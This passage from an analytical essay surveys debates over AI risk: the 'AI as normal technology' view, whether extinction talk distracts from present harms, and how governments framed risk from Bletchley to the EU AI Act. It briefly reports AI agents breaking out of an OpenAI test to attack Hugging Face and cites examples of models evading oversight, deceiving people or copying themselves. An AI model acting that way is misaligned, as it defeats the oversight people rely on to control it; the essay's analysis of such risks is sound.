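Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had opposed the 2023 call for a pause, think that even rapid progress in AI will change society slowly. They set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, the same month as Toner's essay and *AI 2027*. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool people can keep under control, and they expect its largest economic and social effects to take decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word does not mean unimportant.

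Narayanan and Kapoor separate several steps that other forecasters often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies turn it into products. People then have to choose to use the products and learn how, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Each step has its own limits on speed, so a better model speeds up the first step but does little to change a hospital's procedures or a court's rules. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, they gave the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

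This argument does not depend on AI progress slowing down, so a disappointing model does not support it and a breakthrough would not weaken it. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, interest in the essay rose, and Narayanan and Kapoor told new readers that they might have misunderstood it.

In Prunkl and Whittlestone's 2020 terms, Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that advanced capabilities are near and still place most of the impacts far away. They therefore disagree with *AI 2027* mainly about how capabilities lead to impacts. They also changed their vocabulary. They renamed their newsletter, formerly *AI Snake Oil*, after the essay, and explained that they were turning from the "present-day and near-term impacts" of AI to its medium-term future.

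Their case is strongest for jobs and economic growth. A company cannot replace its accountants with AI until someone has reorganised the work, and regulators may forbid some uses. The case is weaker for dangers that do not need society's cooperation. The *guide* says that risks, like benefits, are realised "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed", but the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that giving agents the means to reach outside systems is a kind of deployment, and that better barriers around the agents would have prevented the harm. That is reasonable, but if a test can count as deployment, the slow adoption of AI by hospitals and courts does not protect against this kind of harm.

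They had also written that keeping AI under control did not seem "particularly hard" and needed no scientific breakthrough. OpenAI's failure shows that the precautions a leading company took were inadequate, but it does not refute this claim, since a company can neglect an easy precaution.

The two men have since paid more attention to AI that improves itself. In 2025 they hardly discussed it, and thought it would not lead to superintelligence because obstacles outside the machine would remain. Narayanan still defended the framework in *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), "unless and until" there was a break with the past, such as one caused by self-improving AI. He added that he was not very worried about that possibility.

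By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expected capabilities to keep improving quickly (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). They were founding a research organisation, and the first item on its agenda was measuring progress towards self-improvement. In their early results, expert reviewers had clearly rejected papers written by AI agents, which suggested that agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. They thought existing tests were misleading because most use tasks whose success is easy to check.

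They still held their view of society. Their example was medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. They criticized people who assume that a superintelligence would remove such obstacles, and people who point to the obstacles and stop there. They wanted to find out whether drug testing could become faster without becoming less safe.

### Nearer AI and nearer harm

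Even if AGI is near, a catastrophe may not be, because much of the fear concerns AI far beyond human level, which may come soon after AGI or much later. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander estimated the gap between AGI and an AI that could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a year. He gave a 25% chance that the gap would be less than two years, 50% that it would be less than ten, and 75% that it would be less than 50. Someone who expects AGI in 2032 and accepts these odds would give the more powerful AI an even chance of arriving after 2042.

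The AI researchers who answered AI Impacts' 2022 survey expected a longer gap. Their median estimate was a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 60% chance within 30 years.

Even a very powerful AI would cause a catastrophe only if its goals or its users were dangerous and nobody stopped it. Predicting when such an AI will arrive does not establish whether either condition will hold. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, just over half of respondents called the problem of machines pursuing badly specified goals very important or among the most important in the field. But respondents did not generally consider it more valuable to work on at the time than other problems in AI. A person can therefore expect human-level AI within a few decades and take the danger seriously without giving it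 priority over other problems.

Serious harm can also come before AGI. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were far from being AGI, and in Kasirzadeh's scenario of gradual collapse, ordinary systems cause most of the damage.

Kokotajlo's record shows that forecasts of a technology can be accurate even when forecasts of its effects are not. In 2021, before ChatGPT, he wrote the essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with him about most of what comes next, call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate". Kokotajlo conceded on a podcast with one of the two that its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction.

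## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

In 2016, Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo complained that fears about AI's future were distracting researchers. The people who had those fears then were mostly other researchers and a few famous technologists. In spring 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4, many more people began to talk about extinction, and critics made the same complaint. At first, both sides argued mostly without data.

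### Four texts from 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. According to the extract in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), the letter also called for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Its four questions, quoted by AI Snake Oil, concerned propaganda, lost jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace us, and "loss of control of our civilization". The letter listed present and future dangers together and proposed one remedy for all of them, although a pause in training new models would do little about propaganda from models already on sale.

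The letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots". Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their two co-authors did not welcome the citation. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. The summary in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, on the website of Gebru's research institute, DAIR, attributes the harms to "people and corporations deploying automated systems". They therefore disagreed with the letter about who causes harm as much as about when it will come.

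In May 2023, more than 350 researchers and executives, including Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's Sam Altman, signed a one-sentence statement calling for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). The statement does not describe the risk as near-term or long-term, or compare extinction with bias or any other harm from AI, so a signatory could have thought that biased software deserved just as much work.

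The journal Nature replied in June with an editorial telling people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday "when AI poses risks today". According to *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how people assess risks in public, the editorial ended by contrasting "fearmongering narratives" with "actual risks". It moved from the timing of risks in its headline to the evidence for them in its ending, and so treated a future risk as an unreal one.

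*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* also summarises the editorial's reasons. Nature's editors thought doomsday talk encouraged countries to race each other, which brought AI companies investment and weakened calls for regulation. They also thought such talk let a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. These are claims about cause and effect, so evidence can count for or against them.

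### The argument as a testable claim

The distraction argument is that people would give present harms more attention or money if they talked less about extinction. Nobody can observe what would have happened with less of that talk, so an increase in coverage of present harms wouldn't refute the argument. Suppose newspapers ran 100 articles about biased software in the year before the extinction statement and 150 in the year after. AI was in the news far more in the second year, so without the statement the number might have been 200, which would support the argument, or 120, which would count against it.

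"Attention" can mean public concern, news coverage, lawmakers' time or research budgets. Talk of extinction might affect one of these without affecting the others.

Torben Swoboda and six colleagues laid out the premises in *Examining Popular Arguments*. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate debates on policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
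- It lets AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
- It leads politicians to write laws for future AI.

The second premise is that if talk of extinction has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harms AI causes today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it was happening, whether the talk had caused it, and whether it would take anything away from dealing with present harms.

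Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of extinction was responsible, and thought a simpler explanation was that ChatGPT had prompted both the investment and the alarm. They attributed executives' prominence to wealth and power, which executives in other industries also have. They pointed out that tobacco and energy executives usually played down the risks of their products.

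That comparison does not fully answer the criticism. The critics suspect AI executives of playing up dangers that nobody can yet sue them over while playing down those that could already lead to lawsuits.

The analysis's strongest example on legislation comes from California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and job losses. These examples show that politicians had not forgotten present harms, but not how many more bills Newsom would have signed, or how much stronger the order would have been, if nobody had mentioned extinction.

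Swoboda and colleagues called the distraction claims "largely unsupported", but accepted that there could be some trade-offs. For example, money spent on cleaning a model's training data to reduce bias might do nothing to prevent extinction. One of the seven, Risto Uuk, worked for the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter. Another, Carina Prunkl, had criticized the near-term and long-term labels in 2020.

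### Five headlines and 10,800 people

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the most direct test, three online experiments with members of the public in the first half of 2024. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, recruited 3,000 Americans for the first experiment, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. They balanced the samples by gender and political ideology, and nobody took part twice.

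Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that groups of participants would read about different subjects in similar prose. One group read five headlines, with a few lines of text under each, that presented AI as a potential catastrophe. Another group read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none.

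The participants then answered up to three kinds of question about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits: how likely AI was to cause the outcome or be capable of causing it ("capability"), how probable the outcome was within ten years ("likelihood"), and how significant it would be if it happened ("impact"). The first study included only the capability question. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question might mix likelihood with impact, so they asked about those separately in the second study and about all three in the third.

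The table gives the estimated effects of reading the extinction headlines.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
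| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of a change at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually take values below 0.05 seriously. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance and adjusted their P values because, even if all 69 were false, about three would pass that threshold by luck.

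If talk of extinction distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen, but only one of the seven ratings did. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment. The larger third study did not reproduce it. Chance is probably the best explanation, but an effect limited to Britain is possible because only the second study had British participants.

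People also worried more about immediate harms to begin with. In the third study, all the groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is a little surprising because existential harms include human extinction.

The article's title is firmer than its results. Hoes and Gilardi write that they did not find "consistent evidence" of distraction. Hoes said in a University of Zurich announcement that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". Some people worried about extinction went further. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the website LessWrong, cited the study as evidence that the distraction claim "simply is not true". It treated the result as more credible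 because Hoes had called extinction "sci-fi doom" when announcing it, and so was hardly biased in favour of people with such worries.

### What ratings leave out

The distraction argument is mostly about limited resources, such as hearings, grants and newspaper space, but the main results of the experiments concern ratings, which participants don't have to ration. A participant who gives extinction a nine can also give bias a nine, while a parliamentary committee with time for only one more hearing this year has to choose between them.

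The treatment was also small. By February 2024, people in every group had lived through nearly a year of news about extinction, so the experiments measured the effect of five more headlines. And because the control group read nothing, any effect may come partly from having just read about AI, whatever the headlines said. That might explain why the extinction headlines in the first study also made people think AI more capable of causing immediate harm.

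Research on campaigning offers some support for Hoes and Gilardi. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that messages about existential risk had not produced sustained public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death. Concern rose more when messages mentioned jobs, relationships and mental health. If warnings about extinction struggle to hold the public's attention, they are unlikely to draw all of it away from present harms. But this research dates from November 2025, before the much louder warnings of the following autumn.

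*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review, treats the experiments as evidence against a "simple individual-level distraction hypothesis" but leaves open how talk of extinction affects public agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. That could happen even if no individual voter cared less about those harms.

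### Searches, grants and senators

Swoboda and colleagues took some of their evidence about institutions from a check that Grunewald made in late 2023. Grunewald, who worked in AI governance, leaned towards the people worried about extinction but thought neither side had bothered to look at the data.

Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" had increased since the spring, when extinction was in the news. Interest in most of the organisations that study present harms had held steady or grown. Grunewald then tried to separate the effect of interest in extinction from the effect of interest in AI generally. In this model, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk went with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright. For most other topics, the effect was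 indistinguishable from zero. Grunewald acknowledged that any of these patterns could have other causes, so it is unclear whether interest in extinction drew attention away from copyright.

Grants also suggest that talk of extinction has not drawn funding away from work on present harms. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021, and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. It gave Gebru's institute $1 million over three years in 2021, and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. These figures make a sudden collapse in funding very unlikely, but they would not yet reflect a slow change in priorities, because foundations can take months to approve a grant.

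AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates the effects of automated systems, thinks funding for the two causes is badly out of balance. In its position paper, Loi and colleagues write that Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. That is far more than the grants to Gebru's institute, but it doesn't show that money was diverted, because such donors might never have funded work on current systems, as Victoria Krakovna argued in 2018. To show diversion, someone would have to find a donor who moved money from work on current systems to safety research, or who would otherwise have funded work on current systems.

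Loi and colleagues are more persuasive about competition within alignment research. They worry that work on extinction leaves too few resources for risks such as AI that manipulates its users' emotions. The two subjects share funders, laboratories and specialists, so funding for one is more likely to reduce funding for the other.

Loi and colleagues' evidence about lawmakers concerns access. In 2022 an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of the four senators who led a series of forums on AI policy in 2023 and 2024. They call this a direct channel of influence between effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, and the people writing AI policy. It may well have been one, but whether it crowded out discussion of present harms depends on what the forums discussed and what they would have discussed otherwise.

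The UK House of Lords thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and disinformation, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. However, a Lords committee would not rule out catastrophe. Swoboda and colleagues granted that the British government's 2023 summit had emphasised existential risk, but thought international meetings naturally take up global problems.

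Better tests would use evidence that survey experiments cannot provide. Researchers could count the hours that legislative committees spent on each kind of risk before and after spring 2023, and compare countries where extinction was a prominent topic with countries where it was not. They could also check whether companies that warned of extinction lobbied against laws on liability or discrimination.

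### The argument returns

In May 2026 Emily Bender was still making the distraction argument. She told the BBC that AI companies wanted people to "look over here" and ignore environmental damage and exploited workers (Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026). The argument had a much larger audience four months later.

Jacob Coxon warned about AI on leaving Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) reproduced a copy of Hubinger's post that showed 37.2 million views. Within days, Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had joined calls for AI development to slow down.

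In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) found it suspicious that tech executives were warning of extinction just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Whatever they believed, she wrote, the talk was "highly convenient" for them. But the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's posts had also come shortly before the warnings, so the timing is consistent with sincere concern as well as cynicism. Executives trying to protect their industry would also be unlikely to call for it to slow down, unless they expected nobody to act on the call.

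Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticized the AI companies, believed that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic meant their warnings and were not using them as a marketing trick, but he objected to the consequences. He argued that a decade of such talk had made the companies richer and more powerful, because whenever somebody predicts doom, "VCs toss in billions more". This is a stronger charge than distraction, because it accuses the people giving the warnings of helping to cause a present harm, the concentration of power.

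Marcus's claim has the same problem as the 2023 version, since better models attract investment and warnings at the same time. Investors may well reason that a technology capable of ending the world must be worth owning, but Lennard mentioned that AI shares had fallen during the September alarm. A few days of share prices are weak evidence about ten years of venture capital investment, but they don't suggest that fear reliably raises money.

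In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), science writer Philip Ball accepted that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere. But he cited science policy expert Jack Stilgoe's point that talk of existential threats can create a smokescreen for real dangers, whether or not anyone intends it. His main example was how people assigned responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in. Many reports said that the AI had "gone rogue", which made it sound like the culprit. But computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that OpenAI had turned off safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet.

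Ball concluded that the AI was not out of control, because its operators could have switched it off at any time "had they been paying attention". He was probably right by the usual definitions of loss of control. But an off switch offers little protection if nobody notices that it is needed, and safety researchers have worried about that for years.

In this case, people concerned about extinction and people concerned about present harms focused on the same event. They disagreed about whether it was a warning about machines or a failure by a company. It could be both, and a rule requiring companies to secure their tests would address both.

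A second article by Ball, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, described extinction as a story that the AI industry had imposed. This is doubtful as history, because I. J. Good, Bostrom and Yudkowsky all raised the danger long before the industry did. The industry has, however, given it more publicity than they could.

Gebru made the political version of the argument most directly in a Democracy Now! interview on 1 October 2026, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight*. She accused Musk, Altman and Amodei of marketing faulty systems as "superintelligent" while lobbying to police themselves and so avoid liability under existing laws. She called this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

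Two days earlier, President Trump and the heads of several AI companies had signed voluntary safety standards at the White House, according to the introduction of *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026). This is the kind of outcome Gebru's theory predicts, since the companies were seen to act on safety without accepting new legal duties. But it does not show that fear of extinction led to the agreement. A government reluctant to regulate might have preferred voluntary standards anyway, and the companies might have asked for them for other reasons.

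Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, made a milder complaint. "Obviously we should worry about the apocalypse," he said in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026), but he feared that this worry left no room for anything else. He wanted policies that would encourage companies to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them, and more thought about what AI was doing to schools. The interview opened with a question about extinction, which slightly supports his complaint.

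Grunewald suggested in 2023 that the dispute was about the size of the risks, and that if people agreed on how likely extinction was, they would stop arguing about whether it was a distraction. That is probably true of Gebru and Ball, who think the danger is imaginary or badly exaggerated. Mollick fits this explanation less well, because he accepted the worry and still thought it was taking up too much of the conversation. He could be right about that even if Hubinger's 10% estimate is accurate.

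### A changing list of real harms

One could reply to the critics that their list of "real" problems keeps changing. In 2016 it consisted largely of biased algorithms. If it now includes autonomous weapons and swarms of AI agents, then harms once considered speculative have become real, and people who were told to ignore them should have prepared for them. The lists support only part of this argument.

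| Source | Main examples of real harms |
|---|---|
| Crawford, 2016 | Inequality and bias at work, at home and in the courts |
| Scientific American, 2023 | Wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation, deepfake pornography, discrimination, wage theft |
| Lennard, September 2026 | Data centres, AI in war, AI in classrooms |
| Ball, September 2026 | Fraud, AI-generated child abuse images, breach of copyright, deepfakes that undermine democracy |
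| Mills, interview with Mollick, November 2026 | Effects on jobs, damage to schools |

The leading examples from 2026 do not include bias, and Lennard gave AI "war machines" a prominent place. Military AI is an awkward case, though, because both camps had worried about autonomous weapons for years.

Agent swarms are not on these lists. Ball discussed the attack on Hugging Face as a case of poor security and misleading language, not as a new kind of danger. The critics may be underrating the danger from swarms. Someone who had strictly followed their advice since 2016 would have studied courts and hiring software, and would have had little reason to ask what hundreds of agents might do together.

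The critics can reasonably reply that Gebru and her co-authors asked for rules on transparency and accountability in 2023, and that a company that had to answer for its tests might have guarded them better. The changing list also does not show that the critics were wrong about any particular year, since the defendants in Broward County received their scores whether or not anyone foresaw the agents.

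The reply does weaken the habit of treating "real" and "future" as opposites. If a harm counts as real only once it has happened, nobody will be ready for the next one.

### Accepting the risk and rejecting the focus

Loi and colleagues at AlgorithmWatch want both "robust guardrails for the uncertain future" and action on concrete harms. They reject AGI as the sole focus, partly because, they argue, people who treat its arrival as inevitable stop asking whether anyone should build it. AlgorithmWatch's work includes methods for assessing how an AI system affects people's fundamental rights, and tests of the information chatbots give about elections in Germany and Switzerland.

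They also explain why long-term risks might displace present ones even among people who care about both. Some longtermists, who think the far future should dominate our decisions, count future lives as Baum's futurists did, and no present harm can outweigh the total number of those lives. Loi and colleagues conclude that near-term and long-term work could inform each other in theory, but not while "one framework is designed to override the other".

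Their alternative resembles Atoosa Kasirzadeh's account of gradual collapse. Human rights violations might weaken democracies, which might then fail to cooperate, and the world might be unable to deal with an existential threat. They argue that this route to disaster is about as plausible as misaligned AI, and that longtermists neglect it because it has too many steps to calculate easily. They acknowledge that showing how common this bias is would require empirical research.

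The objection applies to people who reason from trillions of future lives, but by 2026 that was only one of the arguments for worrying about extinction. Carl Shulman's estimate, for example, counted only Americans already alive. When an estimate is limited to living people, extinction does not automatically outweigh every other concern.

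## Which terms have governments used since 2023?

Since 2023, officials have more often sorted AI risks by how advanced the model is, how severe the harm would be, or whether it threatens national security. In 2016, a White House committee had written of "longer-term speculative risks". Researchers had not settled whether talk of extinction was a distraction, and governments needed wording that ministers with opposite views could sign. The old labels were a poor fit because critics could have objected that a summit on "long-term risk" was not urgent.

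### "Frontier AI" before the summit

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to Computer Weekly, he thought nobody needed to be "losing sleep over" existential risks at the time, but that the consequences would be extremely serious if one occurred. He agreed with sceptics that the risks were not imminent and based his case on their severity, much as Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had done when they compared safety research to home insurance.

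His officials described the summit's subject as "frontier AI". *Frontier AI*, the UK government's discussion paper for the summit, defined the term as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The definition doesn't specify a date for "today". If it means autumn 2023, the frontier stays at the level of GPT-4, which a great many models have since passed. If it means whenever someone reads the definition, a model stops counting as frontier AI once its rivals overtake it, although it is no safer than before. The words "or exceed" also cover models that nobody has built yet, so a minister worried about existing chatbots and a minister worried about superintelligence could both accept the term.

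The discussion paper covers harms to society (such as false information, lost jobs and bias), misuse, and loss of control. In the sections on weapons and cyberattacks, it separates current capabilities from projected ones. This is better than labelling a whole risk near-term or long-term, because it shows that hackers were already using AI to write convincing phishing messages, while fully autonomous attacks were still a forecast.

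The paper also records that experts disagreed about loss of control. Many thought it very unlikely, and some argued that focusing on it distracted from present harms, while many others thought it was a real possibility and could be permanent. The paper cites surveys in which the median researcher put the chance of human-level AI by 2035 above 10%, but adds that many researchers, perhaps most, did not expect it within twenty years. The reviewers included Yoshua Bengio, Paul Christiano and Arvind Narayanan, who disagree about a great deal. They only commented on the paper, which the government said was not official policy.

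Some time labels remained in use. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) said that frontier models were likely to become more capable in the "short term". The phrase is used there to forecast technological progress, not to define a class of risk.

### "In the here and now"

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent Sunak an open letter. The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and trade union federations that represent tens of millions of workers. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) reports that they thought the event was "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of frontier systems. They wrote that people were feeling the harms of AI "in the here and now".

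The government had avoided the phrase "long-term", but its critics took "frontier" to mean much the same thing, with some reason. They cited workers fired by an algorithm, loan applicants profiled by postcode, and residents subject to discredited predictive policing. Much of the software behind such decisions is far less advanced than GPT-4, so a summit on frontier AI would leave it out however much damage it was doing. Limiting the summit by capability therefore excluded many of the same harms as limiting it to long-term risks would have.

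The letter's signatories also objected to who had been invited. They said the companies building frontier systems were helping to shape the rules, while unions and affected communities had little say. The focus on frontier models made this more likely, because only a handful of companies could build them and had inside knowledge of them.

However, the signatories argued that dealing with present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks", which is close to what the White House committee had said in 2016. Amnesty International's *Artificial intelligence summit must not ignore severe rights harms* (2023) more bluntly urged the summit not to be led by "speculative discourses" on existential threats.

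### Harris asks whose existence is at stake

On the first afternoon of the summit, US Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech at the American embassy in London (Harris 2023, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*). She began with AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons, which she said people often called existential threats because they could endanger humanity. Neither threat requires a superintelligence or a machine that escapes control.

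She then described threats that were already causing harm and "which, to many people, also feel existential". Her examples were a faulty algorithm that throws an elderly man off his healthcare plan, an abusive partner who threatens a woman with explicit deepfake photographs, and biased facial recognition that sends a young father to prison. After each example she asked whether that was not existential for the person or the family, and she also asked whether a flood of AI-generated disinformation was not existential for democracy.

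Harris extended the word "existential" from threats to humanity's existence to threats to one person, a family or a political system. This let her take extinction seriously without accepting that it was the only serious subject. But if the word covers both a cancelled health plan and an engineered plague, officials can no longer use it to tell them apart.

Harris called for governments to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals, communities and institutions. This spectrum arranges harms by how many people they affect, not by when they occur. She still separated the harms that AI was "currently causing" from the rest, but timing no longer decided what counted as AI safety. The speech also leaves open what a regulator should do first, since the spectrum doesn't rank harms by priority.

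### What the countries signed

The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). It does not contain the words "existential", "extinction", "near-term" or "long-term".

The order of paragraphs in the Bletchley Declaration suggests how the negotiators reached agreement. They first listed areas of daily life where organisations already used AI, such as housing, employment and justice, and wrote that it posed significant risks there too. They affirmed "the necessity and urgency" of addressing fairness, bias, privacy and deceptive content. They then turned to frontier AI, where they saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They described loss of control as "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase governments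 could accept without endorsing the view that machines might take over.

The countries described both kinds of harm as urgent in this text, but they put frontier risk first, despite the even tone of the opening paragraphs. They called it "especially urgent" to understand the risks at the frontier, and the agenda they set for themselves concerned those risks. For the other issues, they mostly welcomed work already under way elsewhere. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) likewise described the purpose of the meeting as the safe development of frontier AI.

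The declaration also widened the definition of "frontier" AI to include narrow AI whose potentially harmful capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The discussion paper had left out powerful narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The addition makes sense if the worry is biological weapons, because a specialised design tool could be more dangerous than a chatbot. It also meant that "frontier" had begun to describe a system's capacity for serious harm as well as how general it is.

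### "Severe risks" in Seoul

At the next summit, in South Korea in May 2024, leaders from ten countries and the EU issued *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024). They called safety, innovation and inclusivity interrelated goals, and wrote of the challenges that AI "presents and may present". A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to a more detailed statement.

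The ministers called for protection against "the full spectrum of AI risks", the phrase Harris had used six months earlier. They said this meant risks from current systems, frontier systems and systems that people might build in future. They named all three periods without ranking them, so no minister had to accept that one mattered more than another.

Most of the specific promises concerned "severe risks". The ministers' two examples were a model that could meaningfully help people outside government develop or use chemical or biological weapons, and a model with the "capability or propensity" to evade human oversight, for instance by getting round safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work out the thresholds at which a risk would be severe unless someone reduced it, and hoped to have proposals ready for the following summit, in France.

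People could agree that a danger was "severe" without agreeing on how likely it was or when it would come. A minister who thought machines would never evade oversight could still accept that it would be serious if they did. The second example described something that most people in 2024 expected from future systems. When OpenAI's models broke out of a test two years later, the description still applied, whereas a list headed "long-term risks" would have needed correcting.

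But the ministers had only promised a threshold. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this promise as a main result of the summit. Sixteen companies made a similar promise. According to the UK government, each would publish a framework stating when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable", and in extreme cases would not develop or deploy a model. The companies would set the thresholds themselves, and would take input from governments where they thought it appropriate.

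China did not sign the ministers' statement, although MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that it had attended their meetings. It is unclear whether the wording was the reason, but China had signed the Bletchley text, which called for much less.

The French summit in February 2025 produced a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that set no thresholds for severe risk. The United States and Britain declined to sign it. The British government complained that it did not deal adequately with national security.

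### "Systemic risk" in European law

The European Union needed a term that would hold up in court. Bank regulators use "systemic risk" for the danger that one failure will bring down a whole financial system. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, gives the phrase a different meaning. Under the definition in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a systemic risk has to meet three conditions:

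- It is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced ones.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread widely as other companies build the model into their products.

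The words "actual or reasonably foreseeable" give present and future harm the same legal standing, so a company cannot ignore a danger just because it is years away. The company can still argue that nobody could reasonably have foreseen the danger, which turns the old dispute over whether a risk is speculative into one about foresight. This is an improvement, because courts have long experience deciding what a careful company should have foreseen and none deciding what counts as long-term.

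Under *Article 51* of the Act, officials presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. If 10,000 chips each performed a thousand trillion calculations per second, they would need a little under 12 days to do that many. The European Commission's Q&A, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, puts the cost of such training at tens of millions of euros. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its impact is equivalent, for example because it has so many users.

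The same answers describe systemic risks as coming from the most advanced models "at any given point in time", so the European frontier moves, a point the British definition had left open. The law's threshold, however, is a fixed number. In 2025 the independent experts who had led the drafting of guidance for companies warned about this in a statement accompanying *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's copy of that guidance. They had assumed that the rules would apply to between 5 and 15 companies, but estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years, many of them no longer near the frontier. The Commission can change the number, but it was still 10²⁵ in the version of the law dated 27 July 2026.

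### How discrimination left the list

An explanatory passage of the Act gives examples of systemic risk. Those excerpted on the Future of Life Institute's website include models that copy themselves, harmful bias, disinformation and a chain reaction that could affect an entire city. Much of this wording also appears in a code of conduct that the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, published two days before the Bletchley summit. Both texts list bias and self-copying models together, without assigning them to different debates.

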